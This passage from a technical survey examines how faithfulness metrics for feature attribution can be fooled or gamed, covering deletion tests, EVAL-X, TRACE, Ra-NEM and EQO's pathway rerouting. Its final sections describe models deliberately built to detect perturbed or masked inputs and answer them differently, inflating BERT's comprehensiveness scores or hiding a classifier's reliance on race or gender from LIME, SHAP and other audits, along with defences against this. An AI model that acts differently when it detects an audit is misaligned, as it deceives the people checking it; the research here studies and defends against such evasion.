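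Another way to match training to testing is to allow only a few masks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each photograph into 16 patches and remove one patch at a time. For the in-domain single-deletion score, they:

1. fine-tune the classifier for 30 epochs, blacking out one random patch in half of the training images;
2. remove each patch of a test image in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls;
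3. add up the attribution scores within each patch;
4. calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

Because there are only 16 possible masks, the network sees all of them during training. Complete and masked images also occur in the same proportions in training as in the test.

Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When Hesse and colleagues removed the patch whose absence did the most damage in each image, accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% afterwards. The drop in accuracy from removing a patch shrank from 34 percentage points to 23. If fine-tuning only made black patches familiar, about a third of the original drop occurred because the patches were unfamiliar. That estimate is probably too high, because the network may also have learned to make better use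 of the remaining patches.

The table compares scores on the original ResNet-50 with scores on the fine-tuned one. A higher score is better.

| Attribution method | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.183 | 0.127 |
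| Gradient × input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM ranks first by a clear margin on the original network, but on the fine-tuned network it ranks below Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline. Across all the methods compared, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.89, so fine-tuning on masked inputs changes some positions but leaves the order mostly the same.

The choice of fill made little difference to the ranking of methods. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random noise instead of black, the ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and with blur the correlation was 0.96. Picard and colleagues had found that deletion rankings depended heavily on the fill, but they removed far more of each image and did not train the network on the fills. Either difference could explain why Hesse and colleagues' rankings were more stable.

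Removing one patch at a time misses evidence that appears in several places, as does removing only "excellent" from a review that also contains "superb". Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that any explanation has to simplify the model. The score also doesn't measure how well a method ranks pixels within a patch. Smaller patches would help, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare well.

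*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs and limits how much of the input the test removes. The limit keeps test inputs close to those the model has trained on, but still allows the test to remove several features together.

Because the correct ranking of attributions is not known, *F-Fidelity* takes one attribution method and adds increasing amounts of random noise to its scores. The noisier versions should be less faithful, so a good test should rank them lower. F-Fidelity recovered this order more accurately than existing tests on images, time series and text. The experiment is well suited to detecting the out-of-distribution problem because noise scatters the top-ranked features, which can make the altered inputs less like the training data. However, ranking noisy versions of one method is easier than comparing methods that make different kinds of mistakes.

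*F-Fidelity* also gives a theoretical argument and experiments to show that, when an attribution is faithful, the number of features in the correct explanation can be inferred from the test's scores. Deletion AUCs don't provide this number.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Fine-tuning produces a new model, and a test of that model may be weak evidence about the original. For example, the classifier that labels a photograph "husky" because of the snow may learn what huskies look like during fine-tuning, because some masked copies hide the snow but keep the dog and the label. A deletion test may then correctly find that the snow hardly matters to the new model, even though the original relied on it.

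One reply is that fine-tuning changes the model very little. Hesse and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original ResNet-50 and the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps were similarly close. But VGG-16 is a different architecture, so this is a lenient standard. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds would have been a better comparison. The model's output could also have changed a lot on a few images despite the small average difference, including images where the original network relied on unusual features.

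A stronger reply is to deploy the new model, so that the tested model is also the one in use. This is realistic because the effects on accuracy are small. Madsen and colleagues make it central to their proposal and call the result a "faithfulness measurable model". They concede that developers have to plan for it in advance. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain decisions that an existing model has already made, or a researcher who can't retrain the model. Madsen and colleagues developed their method for models that learn by filling in masked words, and they expect that adding mask support to models that generate text from left to right would be harder.

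Even if the new model is deployed, the test can fail to distinguish correct from incorrect rankings of features that carry the same information. In the example of the two coins that always match, a model trained on masked inputs to predict the coin from both records learns to use x₂ when x₁ is missing and x₁ when x₂ is missing. Its output for the input (1, 1) therefore stays at 1 until the tester removes both. As with conditional removal, the deletion AUC is the same whichever record the attribution ranks first, even if the model ignores x₂ whenever x₁ is available.

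*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model that learns perfectly from randomly masked inputs will output the probability of each label given the unmasked features. Better masked training therefore brings a deletion test closer to conditional removal.

### A separate evaluator and explanations that contain the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for evaluation, called EVAL-X, and left the original classifier unchanged. EVAL-X learns to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being visible. To evaluate an explanation, the tester gives EVAL-X only the features the explanation selected and measures its accuracy.

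EVAL-X is designed to detect when an explanation method encodes its prediction in its choice of features. Some methods jointly train a selector network, which picks out a few features, and a predictor network, which classifies the input from those features alone. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel per image. The selector identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the choice of pixel, which the predictor learned to decode. Retraining a model on the selected pixels, as ROAR does, would not expose this, because the new model could learn the same code.

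EVAL-X never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the code. Its accuracy on the pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On 300 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, accuracy from L2X's selections was 75.0% with L2X's own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X.

The single pixel is also an unusual input for EVAL-X. Digit images have 784 pixels, so a random mask leaves 392 visible on average, and nearly every mask leaves between 340 and 440. A low score on one pixel could therefore occur because such inputs were rare in training, as well as because information is missing. The conclusion is still safe here because one pixel can't identify a digit. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, but that check is practical only when there are few features.

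Hase and colleagues object that scores from EVAL-X may not reflect the model that people want to explain, since EVAL-X is a different model. The reply about deployment doesn't apply here, because nobody intends to deploy EVAL-X.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that EVAL-X can also miss explanations that encode the answer. They used film reviews and a BERT classifier that was 92.5% accurate. For each word and label, they computed the ratio of the word's frequency in training reviews with that label to its frequency in the others. To "explain" a prediction, they selected the words in the review with the highest ratios for the predicted label. This procedure uses only the classifier's answer, so it can't show how the classifier reached that answer.

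| Words selected | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy is more than 10% below the classifier's. By that standard, ten words were enough to avoid detection.

Their other method queries the evaluator, EVAL-X. Anyone with access to EVAL-X can search a review for a single word that makes it output the predicted label. Someone without access can still cheat by training substitutes for it, because the training procedure is simple and the data are the same. When four substitutes voted on which words to select, EVAL-X reached 91.0% accuracy on the resulting 100-word explanations.

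L2X failed on EVAL-X because it encoded digits arbitrarily, using pixel positions that only its own predictor could decode. Hsia and colleagues' word counts produce a code that any model of film reviews can decode. Suppose a review praises the cast and complains about the script, and the classifier predicts "positive". The procedure selects "wonderful" and leaves out "dull", and EVAL-X, given only "wonderful", also predicts "positive". If the classifier had predicted "negative", the procedure would have selected "dull", and EVAL-X would have predicted "negative" too. EVAL-X treats the visible words as a random sample of the review, although the procedure chose them to match the classifier's prediction.

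After masked training, a classifier shown only "wonderful" will probably predict "positive", even if it relied on other words in the full review. An explanation that selects "wonderful" would then get a good sufficiency score either way, even when the test is run directly on the deployed model. Removing the selected words from the review is a stricter test, because the prediction should hold if the classifier was relying on something else.

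## Attribution methods that share or optimise the test's removal step

Many attribution methods remove features to compute their scores, and a deletion test removes features to check them. If both use the same removal operator, the attribution has already measured part of what the test will measure. For occlusion, the overlap is exact. The occlusion score of feature i is

oᵢ = f(x) − f(r(x, {i}))

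If an attribution ranks feature i first, the deletion curve's value after one removal is D(1) = f(x) − oᵢ, where oᵢ is the feature's occlusion score computed with the test's removal operator. Occlusion ranks the feature with the highest score first, so it gives the lowest possible D(1).

This is true of any model, including one that responds erratically to altered inputs. Suppose blacking out a patch of sky above a dog lowers the probability of "dog" and raises that of "television". Occlusion with black patches gives the sky a high score, and a deletion test with black patches appears to confirm it. Both results come from the same altered image, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the sky mattered.

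ArchAttribute scores a feature by adding it alone to a fully masked input, which is also the first step of an insertion test. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point out that the Shapley value averages many measurements, including this one and occlusion's removal of a single feature from the full input. RISE and Shapley estimates remove features using many random masks, so they share less with any one curve than occlusion does, but they also score better when their removal operator matches the test's.

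### Crossing the two operators

The earlier linear model, with weights (4, 3, 1) and feature values (0.25, 0.8, 0.6), shows what happens when the operators differ. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for two versions of occlusion.

| Attribution | Test sets features to 0 | Test sets features to ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with 0 (order 2, 1, 3) | **2.2** | 11.2 |
| Occlusion with ½ (order 2, 3, 1) | 2.6 | **10.1** |

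Each version scores best on the test that removes features the same way it does. Both are correct, because setting the first feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting it to ½ raises the output by 1. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in text classifiers, where the attribution method that scored best was always the one that removed words the same way the test did.

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) openly uses this kind of matching. Its method scores logical combinations of words, such as one word being present while another is absent. The paper credits its success in word-flipping tests on 170 film-review sentences and 97 longer reviews to queries that capture which words are present and absent during the test.

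One defence of matching the test's removal operator to the attribution method's is that an attribution score is relative to a baseline, so a test with a different baseline checks something the score doesn't describe. This is a good reason to match operators when checking a single attribution. It doesn't apply to a benchmark that compares many methods, because they don't all use the same operator, and some, such as the plain gradient, don't use one at all.

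### Scoring the operator itself

Blücher and colleagues looked for a way to compare operators without involving any attribution method. They remove random patches of a photograph until nothing is left and track the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. The average area under this curve is the R-OMS score, short for "reference-out-of-model-scope":

R-OMS = E[AUC(π)], averaged over random orders π

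A high score means that the network still recognises the original class when many patches are missing, which the researchers take as a sign that its outputs on the altered images are reliable. They track the original class rather than the network's highest probability, which can be misleading. For example, if a generative model paints a duck into the gap, the network may become very confident that the image shows a duck.

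They compared five fills: the average colour of the dataset, patches from a random training image, a colour sampled from the photograph itself, a classical inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. They also varied the network and the number and shape of the patches. Changing the fill had the largest effect, with an interquartile range of 0.188 in the R-OMS score, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the patch shape.

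The same fill can also suit one network and not another. With average-colour patches, a standard ResNet50 had a low R-OMS score, but a second ResNet50 confidently predicted the right class even in heavily masked images. The second network's training had included many kinds of altered images, and Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore patches of constant colour.

The R-OMS score has a serious weakness as a measure of reliability, because an operator that removed nothing would get the best possible score, and infilling that restores the deleted evidence also scores well. The score is therefore better for sorting test settings than for choosing the best one.

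### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues use the R-OMS score to explain why tests contradict one another. Their example combines two fills and two removal orders with three attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and saliency, which uses the plain gradient.

| Fill | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most influential first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |
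| Random training image | Least influential first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Changing either the fill or the removal order moves Integrated Gradients between first and last place, while changing both restores the original ranking. According to Blücher and colleagues, as the R-OMS score changes, one removal order becomes more informative and the other less.

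The limits on each score help explain this. Suppose a harsh fill gives random orders an average AUC of 0.15. Removing the most influential features first can lower the AUC by at most 0.15, so even a very good attribution can score only slightly better than random. Removing the least influential first leaves much more room for improvement. If a gentle fill gives random orders an average of 0.8, removing the most influential first leaves more room instead.

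Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), combines the two orders. Write LIF for the AUC when the least influential features go first, MIF for the AUC when the most influential go first, and R for the average AUC of random orders, which is the R-OMS score. Then:

SRG = LIF − MIF = (LIF − R) + (R − MIF)

The first bracket is the attribution's improvement over chance in one removal order, and the second is its improvement in the other order. R cancels out, so a fill that lowers every curve by the same amount leaves the SRG unchanged.

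The subtraction can also cancel some of the damage that differs between attributions. If an attribution's scattered pattern of holes itself lowers the network's output in both orders, it improves the MIF score but worsens the LIF score, so equal amounts of damage cancel. The damage doesn't fully cancel if it is greater in one order than in the other. For example, removing a compact object leaves one hole in an otherwise complete scene, while removing everything else leaves an isolated object.

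The formula resembles the difference between insertion and deletion scores that other researchers use, but the SRG requires the same fill for both curves. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, report that Schulz and colleagues had already proposed the difference between the two orders in 2019, though without much justification.

Blücher and colleagues report that the SRG ranked methods consistently across 40 removal strategies. Picard and colleagues then tested it on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements. They found that the ranking still depended on the replacement, and they call the SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference between the two results to Blücher and colleagues' choice of replacements, which did not include the ones that remove the most information.

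This criticism shows a limit of the SRG, since a good solution should also work with harsh fills. It doesn't overturn the original result for the strategies that Blücher and colleagues tested. Ranking 12 methods, rather than the six that Picard and colleagues count in the earlier work, also makes it more likely that some will have similar scores and swap ranks.

### TRACE and the best possible order

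Comparisons of this kind judge a test by how it ranks existing attribution methods. Wang and Wang call this circular, because the test is supposed to judge those same methods. The result can depend on which methods a researcher includes. In Wang and Wang's own comparison, changing the replacement had a large effect on the scores of Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, which produce speckled maps, but a much smaller effect on those of Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps.

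They instead look for the order of removal that gets the best score the test allows. Their method, TRACE, relies on the fact that deletion curves depend only on the order of the features. For most-relevant-first deletion, it searches for the order π that minimises the sum of the outputs along the curve:

minimise Σ f(r(x, Tₖ)), where Tₖ contains the first k features in π

The TRACE paper proves that finding the best removal order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. Even 49 patches have about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders. TRACE therefore uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches and keeps the swap if the score improves. It sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid settling on one that no single swap can improve, but does so less often as the search continues. A greedy version needs less computation and removes the patch that lowers the output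 most at each step.

Wang and Wang measured how close TRACE gets to the best order by dividing images into 16 patches and finding the best set of patches to remove at each size. Each larger set doesn't have to contain the smaller ones, as it would in a single order, so the sets' combined score is a limit that no order can beat. In the earlier four-feature example, this limit on the insertion AUC is 0.6, but the best order gets 0.575 because the best single feature is not part of the best pair.

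On ResNet-18, the gap between TRACE and the limit was almost too small to see, so the search had come very close to the best order. With 16 patches, a single ranking can therefore do nearly as well as choosing the best set separately at every size. The concern that no single ranking works well at every size matters less here than it might with individual pixels.

Existing attribution methods are far from this optimum. Wang and Wang divided images into 49 patches, summed the outputs along each curve and subtracted the most-relevant-first total from the least-relevant-first total. On ResNet-18, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8 with zero, mean and blur replacements. Grad-CAM, the best existing method, scored between 16.2 and 17.4. A version of TRACE that optimised the logit instead of the probability scored between 25.0 and 27.3, so it lost part of its lead when its objective did not match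 the test but still did better than every existing method.

They draw four practical recommendations from these experiments:

- Remove patches instead of single pixels.
- Prefer least-relevant-first removal, or combine the two orders.
- Don't worry much about the replacement when removing patches.
- Decide in advance whether the test should measure probabilities or logits.

The case for patches rests on a separate experiment, in which Wang and Wang set random parts of an image to zero. For the same total area removed, the output fell faster with small patches than with large ones. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because the neighbours of a missing pixel usually show what was there. Many small black patches probably disrupt the network more than a few large ones.

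The evidence on whether the choice of replacement matters is mixed. TRACE's similar scores with all three replacements are weak evidence by themselves, because TRACE can find a different order to suit each one. The eight existing methods provide better evidence because nobody tuned them to the replacements. On ResNet-18, their ranking was the same with every replacement, but on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, a different method came first when the replacement changed.

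Wang and Wang prefer least-relevant-first removal, which is insertion in reverse, while Picard and colleagues trust deletion more than insertion. These views seem to conflict, but Wang and Wang are concerned with what each removal order rewards. An attribution can improve its score in a most-relevant-first test by finding a few features whose removal breaks the image, whereas breaking the image lowers the score in a least-relevant-first test. Their heatmaps fit this argument, because the orders optimised for most-relevant-first removal were the most affected by noise when the patches were small.

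*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes what may be an example of such breakage. In its pixel-flipping tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the output at first fell by far the fastest under Integrated Gradients, then levelled off. The paper connects this to adversarial examples and notes that occlusion and LRP did not encounter them.

### A network trained to score well

TRACE has to run the model thousands of times for each image. Møller and colleagues instead train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings that score well on insertion and deletion curves. It reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a heatmap, while the classifier itself stays unchanged. Training repeats these steps:

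1. Run the classifier on a photograph and record the most probable class.
2. Have Ra-NEM score the pixels.
3. Draw a random number k and keep only the k highest-scoring pixels.
4. Fill the rest with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise, chosen at random.
5. Adjust Ra-NEM so that the probability of the recorded class rises.

When choosing the top k pixels, each pixel is either selected or not, so the selection provides no useful gradient. Møller and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the scores before sorting them and using a smooth approximation of the selection to compute gradients. Because k is random, training covers the whole curve.

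Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Across four classifiers, its insertion AUC minus deletion AUC averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and ViT but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per explanation, while RISE took 12.8 seconds. They concede that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area, because it predicts a heatmap without testing it on the image in question.

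Ra-NEM also did better than RISE on a related measure, the share of pixels that must change before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50 the share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE, and on ConvNeXt it was 21.2% and 43.8%. However, all these tests used fills from Ra-NEM's training, so they don't show how well it would do with a fill it wasn't trained on.

As another check, Møller and colleagues randomise the classifier's weights and find that the heatmaps change almost completely. They take this as evidence that Ra-NEM hasn't simply learned to outline objects. But Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal features as input, so randomising the weights would change its heatmaps whether or not they were faithful. Møller and colleagues call the result unsurprising for this reason.

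### Pathway rerouting

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve separately for each image and then examined what happened inside the network. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), uses five masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image. The masks can blend a pixel smoothly between its original value and a plain colour, and each smaller mask lies inside the next larger one. EQO adjusts the masks to raise the logit of the predicted class, with a penalty for keeping too much or too little of the image. The average of the five masks is the attribution.

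The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50. Its last column is explained below, along with the two constrained versions.

| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Share of insertion AUC left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82.2% |
| EQO, looser constraint | 0.626 | 0.093 | 45.8% |
| EQO, strict constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42.2% |
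| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 45.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43.3% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 33.5% |

EQO's insertion AUC is far above that of the best existing method, FG-VCE, which explains a classification by comparing the image with reference images. EQO's deletion AUC is the worst in the comparison. The scatter of its selected pixels may explain both results. In a sample of 100 images explained for VGG16, the largest connected area held only 2.4% of the selected pixels. Scattered pixels can produce a confident prediction on a plain background, but removing them from the full photograph may hide little of the object. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion AUC and the worst insertion AUC.

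Zhang and McMillan suspected that EQO's altered images led the network to the right class by a different internal route, which they call pathway rerouting. As a first check, they used EQO on an all-black image to try to change the network's prediction to each of the other possible classes. It succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of them on five convolutional networks and for 99.5% on a vision transformer.

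The image contained no object, so the evidence must have come from the masks. EQO could combine the black with a second value, zero after the network's usual preprocessing, which is roughly the average colour of the training images. The masks could therefore draw grey patterns on black. This proves that a mask can create evidence for a class. It doesn't show how much of the score on real photographs comes from such patterns, especially since EQO can use many shades of grey, while the insertion test only keeps or replaces each pixel.

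Their second check concerns channels, the maps of filter responses inside a convolutional network. On the unaltered photograph, they switch off the channel whose removal most lowers the probability of the predicted class, then the next, until the probability has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with those channels still off and record what share of the original AUC remains.

EQO kept 82% of its score on ResNet50. Most other methods kept between 38% and 46%, and saliency and Integrated Gradients kept slightly less. In a control with VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method's score. Zhang and McMillan conclude that EQO's score depends much less on the channels that supported the original prediction.

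Part of that difference could also come from measuring probabilities, because EQO maximises the logit and probabilities barely change when a logit is very high. In a two-class model, lowering a logit from 8 to 4 reduces the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982, while lowering it from 2 to −2 reduces it from 0.88 to 0.12. Switching off the same channels could therefore lower both logits by the same amount but leave 98% of one score and 14% of the other. Repeating the check with logits would help show how much of the difference comes from a larger margin rather than a different route.

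Zhang and McMillan also compared the network's internal values during the insertion test with those on the original photograph. In the last block of ResNet50, the mean squared error was 1.494 for EQO, 0.817 for Integrated Gradients and lower for the other methods they list. But the overall direction of the values was closer to the original with EQO than with Integrated Gradients (a cosine similarity of 0.592 against 0.485). Larger internal values could produce EQO's higher error without a new route, so the black-image check remains the clearest evidence.

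### Keeping the network on its original path

Their remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the gradients that EQO sends backwards through the network to optimise its masks. The strict version sets a gradient to zero whenever it would push an internal value further from its level on the original photograph. The looser version only stops EQO from raising the activity of units that were inactive on the original photograph. Neither version changes the network's weights.

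The strict constraint lowers EQO's insertion AUC on ResNet50 from 0.849 to 0.590, and the looser one lowers it to 0.626. Both scores remain above that of the best existing method in that comparison, and both constraints improve the deletion AUC. The reduction in insertion AUC can be larger on other networks. On ConvNeXt, the strict version's insertion AUC was 0.513, below Grad-CAM's 0.588 and RISE's 0.541.

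With the strict constraint, EQO could turn a black image into only 0.1% of the requested classes. This is close to what the constraint should guarantee, since it stops internal values from moving away from their levels on the black image. One check isn't enough. On VGG16, a third version of ClipGrad kept only 42% of its score after the channels were switched off, similar to ordinary methods, but still turned black images into 95.2% of the requested classes.

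Zhang and McMillan acknowledge several limits. Every step of an insertion test changes the network's internal values, so there is no clear point where change becomes rerouting, and their measures can only rank methods. Switching off channels can create unnatural internal states, which raises the out-of-distribution objection again inside the network. On the vision transformer, a similar check with patches did not separate EQO from two existing methods. They demonstrated rerouting only for insertion with plain or blurred backgrounds in single-label image classifiers. More realistic fills might reduce it.

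### Whether a better score means a better explanation

Optimising a good measure is legitimate in principle. Ra-NEM and TRACE seek the pixels that best preserve a prediction, however many pixels are kept, which is the right goal if one accepts that those are the important pixels. Møller and colleagues see this goal as a generalisation of a common aim, finding a small set of features that keeps the output unchanged. Wang and Wang argue that TRACE's maps also have an unusually clear meaning, because masking the highlighted area changes the prediction and preserving that area keeps it.

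EQO's maps are also correct in this sense, since their pixels do produce the predicted class on a plain background. But this doesn't explain why the network recognised the original photograph. The black-image results show that a mask can produce a class without any evidence from a photograph, so a high insertion score doesn't establish that an attribution explains the original prediction.

This problem is more serious when the optimiser has more freedom. Ranking 50,176 pixels can produce detailed patterns, while ranking 49 large patches allows far fewer arrangements. Wang and Wang's maps became noisier as the patches became smaller, which fits this explanation. Coarse patches should make rerouting harder, though nobody in these studies ran Zhang and McMillan's checks on TRACE.

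Changing the fill is a limited safeguard. EQO trained its masks on random plain colours and still got the highest score when the test used a fixed one. Testing in the opposite order did expose a problem, because EQO had the worst deletion AUC, but subtracting the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC hides it again. On ResNet50 this difference is 0.642 for EQO, against 0.424 for Grad-CAM, the best existing method on that measure. EQO also beats every existing method on it for VGG16 and for a dataset of bird photographs. Zhang and McMillan used the same fill for both curves, so the difference is the SRG, and a method can apparently do well on it through rerouting.

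Wang and Wang end by asking whether the explanation that maximises a metric is the one people want. That question is still open for Ra-NEM. It may be less able than EQO to exploit the network, because it has to learn one rule for thousands of images instead of searching for the best pattern on each. But its training also rewards a high probability from the kept pixels, and Møller and colleagues did not test it on black images or with channels switched off. Its lead over RISE could reflect better explanations, a closer match with the test, or some rerouting.

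## Models that behave differently on perturbed inputs

EQO searches for an attribution that scores highly on a fixed network. Someone could also keep the attribution fixed and change the network. The two hand-built networks in AttributionLab showed that models can agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently to altered ones. A deletion test could therefore give the same attribution a good score on one model and a bad score on the other.

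This possibility makes the out-of-distribution objection more serious. If a model can tell perturbed inputs from real ones, its behaviour on perturbed inputs may have nothing to do with its behaviour on real ones. For example, comprehensiveness is the model's confidence on the complete text minus its confidence after the highlighted words are removed. The model's behaviour on real inputs determines the first value but doesn't limit the second, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If confidence on the complete text is 0.9, comprehensiveness can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9.

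Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that both attribution methods can make a biased classifier look harmless if it behaves differently on perturbed inputs. The metrics that check attributions have the same weakness, because they also run the model on perturbed inputs.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed this with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They fine-tuned BERT on several text datasets and highlighted the top 10% of tokens in each text. They then modified the model so that it detected missing words and, when it found any, gave whatever output raised the scores. On complete texts, the modified model used the original one, so the predictions and highlights stayed the same. The table shows comprehensiveness on Movies, a set of film reviews, and on BoolQ.

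| Highlighting method | Movies, original | Movies, modified | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score for the predictions stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. On two of the other datasets it fell by at most 1.5 points, because the modified model sometimes misclassified complete texts as masked.

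Random highlights on the modified model scored higher than LIME's highlights on the original. The published results for random highlights are identical on Movies and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. The finding doesn't depend on either set, because scores for random highlights also rose from 0.10 to 0.75 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, and from 0.04 to 0.91 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

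The order of the methods also changed. Of the three real methods, LIME scored highest on Movies before the modification and attention lowest, and afterwards the order was reversed. On BoolQ, the new order matches how reliably the modified model recognised the masked texts: 99.8% of the time for LIME, 99.3% for Integrated Gradients, 92.2% for random words and 91.8% for attention. Each method had its own modified model, so these rankings don't compare the methods on one fixed model, but they show that comprehensiveness can end up measuring how easy the test inputs are to recognise.

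The modified model's confidence collapses when the highlighted words are missing, so a defender of the metric could say that the high scores are correct. But the confidence also collapses when random words are missing. The drop is evidence that words were removed, but it provides almost no information about which words the model relied on in the complete review.

### Why the two scores share a maximum of 1

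Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score, so that higher is better for both measures. Write a for the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone and b for its confidence on the remaining words. Then:

comprehensiveness = c − b

sufficiency = a − c

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = a − b

The confidence on the complete text, c, cancels out of the sum. Because a can't exceed 1 and b can't fall below 0, the sum can't exceed 1. A model with c = 0.7 can reach at most 0.7 on comprehensiveness and 0.3 on sufficiency, and increasing c raises the first limit and lowers the second. With LIME's highlights on BoolQ, the modified model reached the maximum sum of 1.00.

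Comprehensiveness had more room to improve than sufficiency. On Movies, the original model's average confidence was still 77.7% after the highlighted words were removed, so it could fall by almost 78 points. Its confidence on the highlighted words alone was 85.8%, so it could rise by only about 14 points. The average gains on Movies were 0.59 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency. BoolQ left more room for sufficiency than Movies did, and the gains there were 0.63 for comprehensiveness and 0.20 for sufficiency.

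Hsia and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They accept that people will try to improve a score, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. However, lowering the error rate on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision, while they raised comprehensiveness scores without changing the explanations.

### Perturbation metrics on deceptive models

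A deceptive model can also make a metric score the wrong explanation higher than the right one. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, tested this on ten models of the kind Slack and colleagues had studied, using three datasets: COMPAS (criminal defendants), German Credit (loan applicants) and Communities and Crime (statistics on places in the United States). On real inputs, each model used only one protected feature, such as race or gender, to make its decisions, so the right explanation was known.

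They compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named an irrelevant feature the model was built to make look important. PGI, which measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked features are perturbed, failed to give the correct explanation the better score for three of the ten models. PGU, which perturbs the lowest-ranked features and scores smaller changes as better, failed for seven.

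The count of seven successes overstates PGI's performance, because the comparison left out explanations that named any other feature. On one COMPAS model counted as a success, PGI gave the right explanation 0.006 and these other explanations an average of 0.067. PGI gave the protected feature the clear top score on only four of the ten models, all four trained on Communities and Crime.

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric called AXE that never runs the model on an altered input. For each case, it finds the most similar real cases, comparing only the features that the explanation ranks highest. It then checks whether the model's outputs on those neighbours predict its output on the original case. AXE scored the right explanation higher for all ten models.

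AXE avoids the problem by measuring how well a feature predicts the model's output across real data. In the example of the two matching coins, x₂ predicts the output of f = x₁ perfectly, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named the coin the model doesn't use. Most of the irrelevant features in the ten models were random numbers, so the experiment hardly tested this weakness.

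### Checking the model's answers to the explainer

Other defences keep LIME and SHAP but try to stop a model from deceiving them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for answers that don't fit the model's behaviour on real cases. Their auditor collects real cases and records the model's decision on each. For every altered input that LIME or SHAP sends to the model, the auditor then finds the nearest real cases and computes:

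score = d(other) / [d(other) + d(same)]

Here d(same) is the distance to neighbours that received the same decision as the altered input, and d(other) is the distance to neighbours that received a different one. If these distances are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the decision is inconsistent with those for nearby real cases. If altered inputs have many more low scores than real ones, the auditor concludes that the model is behaving differently on them. To repair an explanation, the auditor discards the low-scoring inputs and generates new ones until there are enough.

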